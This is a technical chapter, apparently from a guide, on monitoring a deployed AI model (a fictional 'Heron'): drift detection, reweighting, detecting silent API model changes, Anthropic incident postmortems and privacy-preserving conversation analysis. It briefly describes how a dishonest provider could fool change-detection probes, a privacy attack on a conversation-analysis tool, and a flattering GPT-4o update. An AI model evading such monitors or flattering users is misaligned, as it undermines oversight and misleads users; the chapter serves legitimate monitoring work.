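In the last row, Heron has improved at both kinds of request, but its average is five points lower than in September.

Reweighting separates the two effects. The team applies September's mix to November's results, which gives 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 61% = 85%. The change in quality therefore raised the overall result by one point, and the change in mix lowered it by six. To reweight individual conversations, the program multiplies each one by the old share of its group divided by the new share, so a factual question counts 1.33 times and a request for advice 0.5 times. The unequal weights reduce precision somewhat, so here 10,000 reweighted conversations are about as informative as 8,600 ordinary ones.

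The choice of mix can affect the measured gain. If only personal advice had improved, by five points, the overall gain would be one point with September's mix and two with November's. The team should therefore pick a reference mix before it sees the results. It should also keep reporting the plain average, 79% in November, because that reflects what users experienced that month.

Anthropic (2026) made a similar adjustment for task differences in its March Economic Index report on how people use Claude. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude. Some of that gap arose because experienced users bring different tasks. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about three points.

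Reweighting corrects only for shifts between groups that the team has defined. If requests for personal advice move from birthday presents to divorces, satisfaction within that group will fall, and this will appear in the reweighted result as a loss of quality.

Bad answers can also change the mix of requests. Suppose satisfaction with Heron's personal advice falls from 60% to 50%, and half of the people who wanted advice stop asking. Advice now makes up 11% of requests, and average satisfaction rises from 84% to 85.6% even though nobody is getting better answers. The team should track the number of requests in each group as well as its share.

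### Detecting a change in requests

There is no standard method yet for detecting drift after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops for the US standards agency NIST, lists it among the unsolved problems.

The simplest way to detect a shift is to label a random sample of requests each week by topic and language, record their length, and plot each category's share and the request lengths over time. The labelling program needs some of the earlier conversation, because a message like "10 more" has no clear topic on its own. For length, the median and the longest 5% are more useful than the average, which a few long pasted documents can distort. Category shares are easy to understand, but they don't show changes within a category.

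**Distance between embeddings.** An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The team embeds a sample of old requests and a sample of new ones, then calculates

D = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new request) − (average distance between two old ones) − (average distance between two new ones)

If the two samples come from the same distribution, D will be close to zero. If the three averages are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.84, D is 1.70 − 0.80 − 0.84 = 0.06. To find out whether chance could produce this value, the program pools all the requests and splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes 999 times, recalculating D each time. If four of the random splits give a D of 0.06 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. This test can detect changes that nobody made a category for, but it doesn't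 identify them. Someone still has to group the new requests by similarity and read the groups that grew.

To check whether requests have changed, the team can train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. It collects equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 54% on 2,000 test requests is 3.6 standard errors above that. The team can then start by reading the requests that the classifier most confidently labels "new".

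The classifier can also succeed by using irrelevant clues. If the app starts adding the date to every message, accuracy will reach 100% even though people want the same things as before. The team should remove such clues first and keep all of a user's messages in the same half of the data.

A shift can be harmful even when old and new conversations are hard to tell apart. The shift from an 80/20 to a 60/40 mix of factual questions and requests for advice lowered average satisfaction by six points. Yet the best rule based on topic, guessing "old" for factual questions and "new" for advice, is right only 60% of the time.

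The classifier can also provide the weights for reweighting. If it gives a request a probability c of being new, and its probabilities are accurate, the right weight is (1 − c)/c. A request with c = 0.75 gets a weight of one third. This method doesn't need topic categories, but a few requests with very small c can dominate the result.

None of these methods can detect a change in P(y|x), because the tenant's question about the deposit looks the same before and after the new law. To detect one, the team has to have people relabel a sample of old requests without seeing the old labels. It could also put an expiry date on reference answers that depend on laws, prices or who holds an office. A sudden rise in user corrections on one topic is another clue, though users can be wrong.

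### Judging whether a shift matters

With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Heron has four million conversations a week. If the share about programming rises from 5.00% to 5.05%, the difference is 3.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about once in 700 comparisons. The shift is probably real, but if programming answers satisfy people 20 percentage points less often than other answers, it lowers average satisfaction by only 0.0005 × 20, or 0.01 points.

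It is better to estimate the effect on the score directly:

effect of the mix = Σ (new share − old share) × satisfaction in the group

The team can then compare this effect with the smallest change that would alter a decision.

A change in what users ask about can also increase the number of dangerous answers while hardly changing the average satisfaction score. If one in 5,000 of Heron's answers about medicines gives a dangerous dose, and answers about medicines rise from 2% to 3% of its 20 million weekly answers, the number giving dangerous doses will rise from 80 to 120 a week.

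Some shifts also reverse on their own. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that personal conversations rose from around 35% of Claude's chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on April 16. Heron's team should compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays and April with the previous April. A seasonal shift can still hurt people while it lasts, so a team that expects tax questions in April should test the assistant on them in March.

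### How people's use of ChatGPT and Claude has changed

Lasting shifts can be large. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. The table gives approximate shares of all messages.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
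| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

A benchmark that matched the traffic of July 2024 would have been out of date a year later. About 12% of its questions would have been requests for technical help, compared with 5% of real messages by then, and 14% would have been requests for information, compared with 24%.

A category of use can grow even as its share of messages falls. Total messages rose more than fivefold over that year, so the number of writing requests more than tripled. Likewise, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, but the number of work messages still grew from 213 million to 716 million a day. Chatterji and colleagues found that work's share fell mainly because existing users changed their behavior, not because new users joined, so a team can't avoid this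 kind of shift by following the same users over time.

Later figures come from Signals, OpenAI's public data on ChatGPT use. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that the share of work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. These figures don't continue the 2025 study's series. For July 2024, writing's share is 34% in Signals and 36% in the 2025 study. The share of work fell within each series, but joining the two would make it appear to rise from 27% in June 2025 to 32.2% in 2026.

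Claude's use also changed quickly between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Anthropic's March report, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, coursework fell from 19% to 12%, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students' winter holidays, partly to programmers moving to its other products, and partly to new, more casual users. Only the holiday effect is likely to reverse by itself.

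### Requests that old logs lack

Users make new kinds of requests when an assistant gains a new capability. When ChatGPT's image generation improved in spring 2025, the share of messages about images and other media jumped, then fell back but stayed well above its earlier level. 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026) reports that the share reached 7.8% after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

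Better performance at existing tasks may also change what people ask. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 19 kinds of business department. Use of the most advanced models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 improved more on a test of professional tasks (correlation 0.34). This is weak evidence, because with only 19 kinds of department the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69.

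If Heron 7 can read photographs and Heron 6 could not, Heron 6's logs will contain almost no photographs. Reweighting those logs can't help, because they have too few examples to reweight. Changed traffic caused only modest errors in the release forecasts by Williams and colleagues, but a major new function could cause larger ones. Before release, the team can search the old logs for requests that Heron 6 had to decline, such as "Can I send you a picture of my lease?", and collect real photographs from volunteers. After release, it should label extra conversations with photographs. It shouldn't build a permanent benchmark from the first week alone, since many people will only be trying out the new function then.

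### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A change in score can mislead even when the questions stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. For the first version of the paper, the researchers asked each model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, and many people concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics.

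But all 500 numbers in the original study were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither usually did the divisions needed to find the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original study gave no evidence of lost capability.

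Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. The figures below for composites follow from their overall results if the March version's score on primes stayed the same.

| GPT-4 version | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | About 70% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version did much better than guessing on this test, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5 and so can be identified by their last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites but not hard ones.

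The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step, but the June version did not. Its average answer was four characters long, down from 638 in the March version. Adding the instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, while the June version's stayed at about 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can break a product that depends on the old behaviour, even if the model still has the ability.

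Heron's team could make the same mistake with a test in which the right answer is nearly always "yes". The team should balance the answers and look at each kind of error separately. If Heron 7's arithmetic score falls, engineers should also try several prompts, including one that asks the model to show its working. If the score recovers, the reward for brevity has probably led the model to leave out its working, and changing the system prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

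### Detecting silent changes from outside

Chen and colleagues could compare two dated versions because OpenAI offered both. But providers often change a model, or the software that runs it, without telling anyone. This matters to companies that build an assistant on another company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. They average each token's log-probability before and after a certain date, then average the absolute changes across tokens. If three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.54, −1.10 and −3.10, the result is (0.04 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.08. Random splits of the pooled replies, like those for embeddings, show whether chance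 could explain a difference of this size.

In tests on deliberately altered models, this distance was larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for repeating a set of algebra questions was 87.8%. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

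Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the words it returns. They set randomness to its minimum and search for prompts where two words are almost tied as the first word of the reply. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one word appears every time. If the tie is exact and the model hasn't changed, three replies to one prompt will still start with the same word 25% of the time. With five independent prompts, this will happen on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

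Over 23 days, this method detected eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware, or an improvement from a decline, so an alarm is a reason to run the regression suite. A dishonest provider could also recognise a prompt like "x" and send it to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by using ordinary prompts. The tester runs each prompt many times through a trusted copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among the results. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Because it needs a trusted copy, the test suits only models with public weights. *API-TAIL* (2026)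 also uses ordinary prompts and allows for legitimate differences in settings and serving software.

A provider can also serve the right model but let it reason for less time. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses that problem, which earlier audits of model identity did not cover.

Heron's makers can run the log-probability test on their own servers. If ratings fall but the log-probabilities haven't changed, they should first check whether the users, the correct answers or the grader have changed. The test would miss some faults in the product, such as a broken search tool.

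### Refreshing a benchmark

A benchmark drawn from September's requests gradually becomes less representative of what users ask. Replacing it every quarter, as Adobe does, is a simple rule, but the best fix depends on what has changed. If a law changes, the team should correct the reference answer immediately and rescore the stored answers. If the benchmark covers the right topics in the wrong proportions, reweighting is enough. The team needs new questions when the benchmark has too few on a topic that now matters, such as photographs, to give a reliable score.

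New questions make old scores hard to compare with new ones, so the team should run both sets on the same versions for a few months. Here are invented results for three versions of Heron:

| Version | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 5 | 78% | 69% |
| Heron 6 | 82% | 74% |
| Heron 7 | 85% | 78% |

If the team had simply switched sets when it released Heron 7, the score would have appeared to fall from 82% to 78%. The overlap shows that Heron 7 is better than Heron 6 on both sets and that the new questions are harder.

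The overlap also gives a rough conversion between the two scores. Between Heron 5 and Heron 7, the old score rose by seven points and the new score by nine, so each point on the new set is worth about 0.78 points on the old one. A later candidate with 80% on the new set would score about 85 + 0.78 × 2, or 86.6%, on the old set. Three versions are too few for a precise conversion, and it may be wrong for a candidate with very different strengths. If the two sets rank the versions in different orders, no conversion will work, and the team should start a new series.

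The team could also keep a few hundred of the old questions permanently, correcting the answers where the facts have changed, to track the assistant over several years.

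## Finding faults in a running assistant

Changes in what users ask can lower Heron's ratings even when nothing is broken. An assistant can also break while in use. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models, calls a failure loud if ordinary monitoring detects it, as with a crash or an error message. In a silent failure, the servers report success and pass every health check, but the answer is bad.

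*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. False alarms were also more common for the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and the data end in February 2024, so monitoring may have improved since.

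*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent. That figure is weak evidence about everyday faults, because the incidents come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. The paper also counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI system.

### From a sampled conversation to a rollback

A monitoring system for Heron could work like this:

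1. Every day, a program draws 2,000 random conversations. With each one it stores the model version, system prompt, app, language and type of server.
2. It removes names, addresses and account numbers. A random code replaces each user's identity, so the team can still count how many people a fault affects.
3. A model judge marks each conversation as a success or a failure, and people check some of its marks.
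4. The program sorts the failures by severity.
5. If the number of failures reaches a limit that the team set in advance, the program alerts the engineer on duty.
6. The engineer finds out whether the fault is real, whom it affects and what changed shortly before it began.
7. If a recent change looks responsible, the engineer restores the previous version and looks for the exact cause afterwards.

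Engineers often roll back before finding the cause. In Microsoft's AI services, code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but code changes made up 7.6% of the fixes, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker remedies.

The alarm limit has to allow for chance. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes, which suits loud failures. Suppose 5% of Heron's conversations normally fail silently. A daily sample of 2,000 will contain 100 of these failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the alarm goes off at 130 and the normal rate is steady, chance alone will trigger it about once every year and a half.

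Careful sampling can reduce the labelling work. Maharaj and colleagues describe how Adobe chooses a set of conversations whose embeddings, as a group, resemble those of all its traffic. In a test on conversations people had already labelled, 400 chosen this way gave error-rate estimates as accurate as those from 555 random ones.

### Adobe's severity classes

Adobe sorts errors by whether users can notice them and recover:

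| Class | Definition | Example from Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | Heron says a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit, but a new law allows only 14 |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong, and the user can't recover | Heron says it can't write letters, however the tenant phrases the request |
| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can recover | Heron explains car leases, then answers correctly when the tenant mentions a flat |

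Adobe concentrates on severity 0 and aims to keep such errors below 5%.

"Looks wrong" is subjective, since a lawyer would notice the outdated deadline and most tenants wouldn't. Adobe therefore has annotators answer a series of narrower questions and uses a decision tree to turn their answers into a class. Experts settle disagreements. For Heron, the first question could be whether the answer is wrong, the second whether a person without special knowledge would notice, and the third whether rephrasing the request produces a correct answer. The deposit answer is wrong, but a person without special knowledge wouldn't notice, so it is severity 0 and the third question isn't needed.

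These classes describe how easily a user can notice and escape an error, not how much harm it does. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of medicine are both severity 0, so Heron's team also needs a scale for harm. Because users can't report errors they don't notice, their complaints will mostly concern severities 1 and 2. A drop in complaints could mean the errors have become more convincing.

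### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and early September 2025.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from September 4, complete on Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
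| Servers produced corrupted text | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Software dropped the most probable next token | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first bug sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even at the original 0.8% rate, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of this. But the requests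 weren't independent. Once a wrong server had answered someone, their next messages were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others.

The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. A workaround had hidden the third bug since December 2024, when engineers added it because their software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed the deeper bug, which was in a shortcut for finding probable tokens, and the same prompt could now succeed on one request and fail on the next.

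Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and its teams normally release changes to a small group first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often corrects isolated mistakes, and a test that scores only the final result doesn't count them. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the bad conversations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

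Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and it committed to running quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

### Three product changes at Anthropic in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced them to three changes in the product. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

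| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| The system prompt demanded short messages | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

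Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change, to medium effort, slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company judged this a good trade because the app had sometimes seemed frozen, but users disagreed. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, and this decision is consistent with that claim only because the model itself stayed the same. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default, and the product got worse for them.

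The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, making the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic believes this also made users reach their usage limits faster. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

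The prompt change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Heron's rewritten prompt also favours short answers, so its team should test it line by line, with a similarly broad set of tests, before release.

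Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever the Claude Code prompt changes. It will also give changes that might lower intelligence a longer trial period and roll them out gradually, and more staff will use the exact version the public gets.

### Why the complaints looked normal

The flattering GPT-4o update reached every user within about a day, and complaints started right away. Each of Anthropic's faults affected what the company calls "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule". One user saw Chinese characters, another got a poor answer from the wrong server, and a third had no problem. No single complaint became common enough to stand out, and in both years Anthropic at first struggled to tell the reports from normal variation. It hasn't published the number of complaints, so outsiders can't judge how easy the faults were to spot.

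Averages can also hide a fault that affects few conversations. Suppose a faulty type of server handles 2% of Heron's conversations, and half of those fail instead of the usual 5%. The overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.9% (0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50%).

| Conversations | Graded per day | Usual failures | Failures with the fault | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 118 | 130 |
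| Faulty servers only | 40 | 2 | 20 | 8 |

The overall alarm has about a 14% chance of going off on any given day, although the fault spoils 40,000 conversations a week. If the servers handled only 0.8% of conversations, as in Anthropic's first bug, the overall alarm would take about two months on average to go off. An alarm that monitored only this type of server would almost certainly go off on the first day.

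A group of related conversations like this is called a slice. *CASPER* (2026) applies the same idea to regression tests, where one failed case is weak evidence about a model whose answers vary, and an overall average is too coarse. A slice works best when the model does uniformly well or badly within it.

Slices have drawbacks too. If a team monitored 100 slices as small as the one in the table, chance would cause a false alarm about every two weeks. The team also has to record whatever defines each slice, and few teams would have thought to record whether a session had been idle for an hour. Heron's team could therefore keep a small random group of users on last week's configuration. If everyone else's conversations fail more often, something in the new configuration is probably responsible, even if nobody has defined the right slice.

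Breaking results into slices cannot help if the team measures the wrong thing. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Reading the conversations in which a silent failure happened is often the quickest way to understand it. But many of them contain private details, and most users haven't agreed to let an engineer read them. Anthropic's engineers can more easily examine conversations that users report as feedback, and such reports helped solve both incidents.

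In 2024, Anthropic introduced a tool for studying the other conversations, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. The program groups similar answers by their embeddings and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
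3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another check removes any summary that still contains private information.

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations and shows analysts only the groups. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. The tool can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. One example was a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. Their conversations were clearly abuse when viewed together, although none broke the rules individually.

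The tool is better at discovering kinds of fault than at counting them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, and summaries tend to make problems sound worse than they are. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The 94% figure applies only to topics, not to judgements about how the assistant behaved. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can compare the groups with the original conversations. If Heron's team used such a tool, the team should include "nothing went wrong" among the possible answers, then measure any suspected fault with a separate grader.

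Minimum group sizes protect privacy but also hide rare faults. Suppose a fault affects 600 of Heron's four million weekly conversations, and the team analyses a random 250,000. The sample will contain about 38 cases, so a minimum group size of 50 would exclude them all from the results. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for studies it shares with outside researchers, which will make this problem worse.

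The protections may not be sufficient either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that private facts can leak despite the tool's several layers of protection. The researchers ran the attack on a local copy of the tool with artificial medical conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. It also points to an audit in which specialists from Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in its published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker. The audit tested a different threat, so it doesn't refute the attack, but an attack on artificial conversations doesn't show that anyone's data has leaked.

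*Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the analyst chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11%, so the result reveals very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data. *Urania* achieves this partly by publishing only keywords that several conversations share. Like a minimum group size, this restriction makes the method poor at finding faults that only a few users have met.

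### NIST's six categories of monitoring

Privacy is one of many obstacles that Rao and colleagues collected for NIST in March 2026. They divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few agreed baselines or alarm limits, and too little data with known correct answers |
| Operation | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many systems |
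| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Complex policies, and little tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

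In every category, monitoring methods lack trusted standards, companies share little information about incidents, monitoring is expensive, and competition encourages companies to release quickly. These findings show what practitioners find difficult, but they don't show which methods work.

The categories overlap. Anthropic's routing bug was an operational fault, but users experienced it as a loss of functionality. If one team at Heron watches the servers and another watches answer quality, both need access to the same record of recent changes.

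### Turning a fault into a test

Once engineers have confirmed a fault, they can add a test that catches it if it returns. Suppose Heron 7 keeps giving the old deadline for deposits. An engineer writes a new question that raises the same problem but contains none of the tenant's details, then checks that the faulty version fails it and the corrected version passes. The engineer also adds variants, including a reworded question and one about a place where 30 days is still correct. Without the 30-day question, a model that always answered "14 days" would pass. Anthropic recommends first writing tests for the failures that affect users most.

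A test often has to recreate the conditions that trigger a fault as well as the user's question. A test for Anthropic's deleted reasoning would have to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. The routing bug would show up only in requests sent through the live routing system, because a test that sent them directly to a healthy server would pass.

In its course on continuous testing, Anthropic advises teams to add new cases from monitoring because old tests become saturated. But even a growing suite tests only for faults that somebody has noticed. As *FailureAtlas* points out, bug trackers contain mostly loud failures, because those are the ones monitoring can detect, and a suite built from such a tracker will have the same bias.

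The team can estimate how much it is missing with a method called Good–Turing estimation. The chance that the next fault is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of faults. If Heron's team has confirmed 300 faults, and 45 of them are the only example of their kind, that chance is 45/300, or 15%. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out faults that the team can't detect, and a major new function can introduce new kinds of fault.

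People can find some of these faults by using the product without a script. Adobe has its own specialists try to make the assistant fail on difficult questions, with a leaderboard to keep them interested. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent with 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing during most of its silent failures. The study selected faults that tests had missed, which partly explains this result. The most productive way to find them was for a person to look at the product as a user would, and the team now does this in a weekly half-hour session in which nobody may write code. A model that reviewed the previous day's output also found real faults, including two of its own. One of these had made it report a complete answer as cut off.
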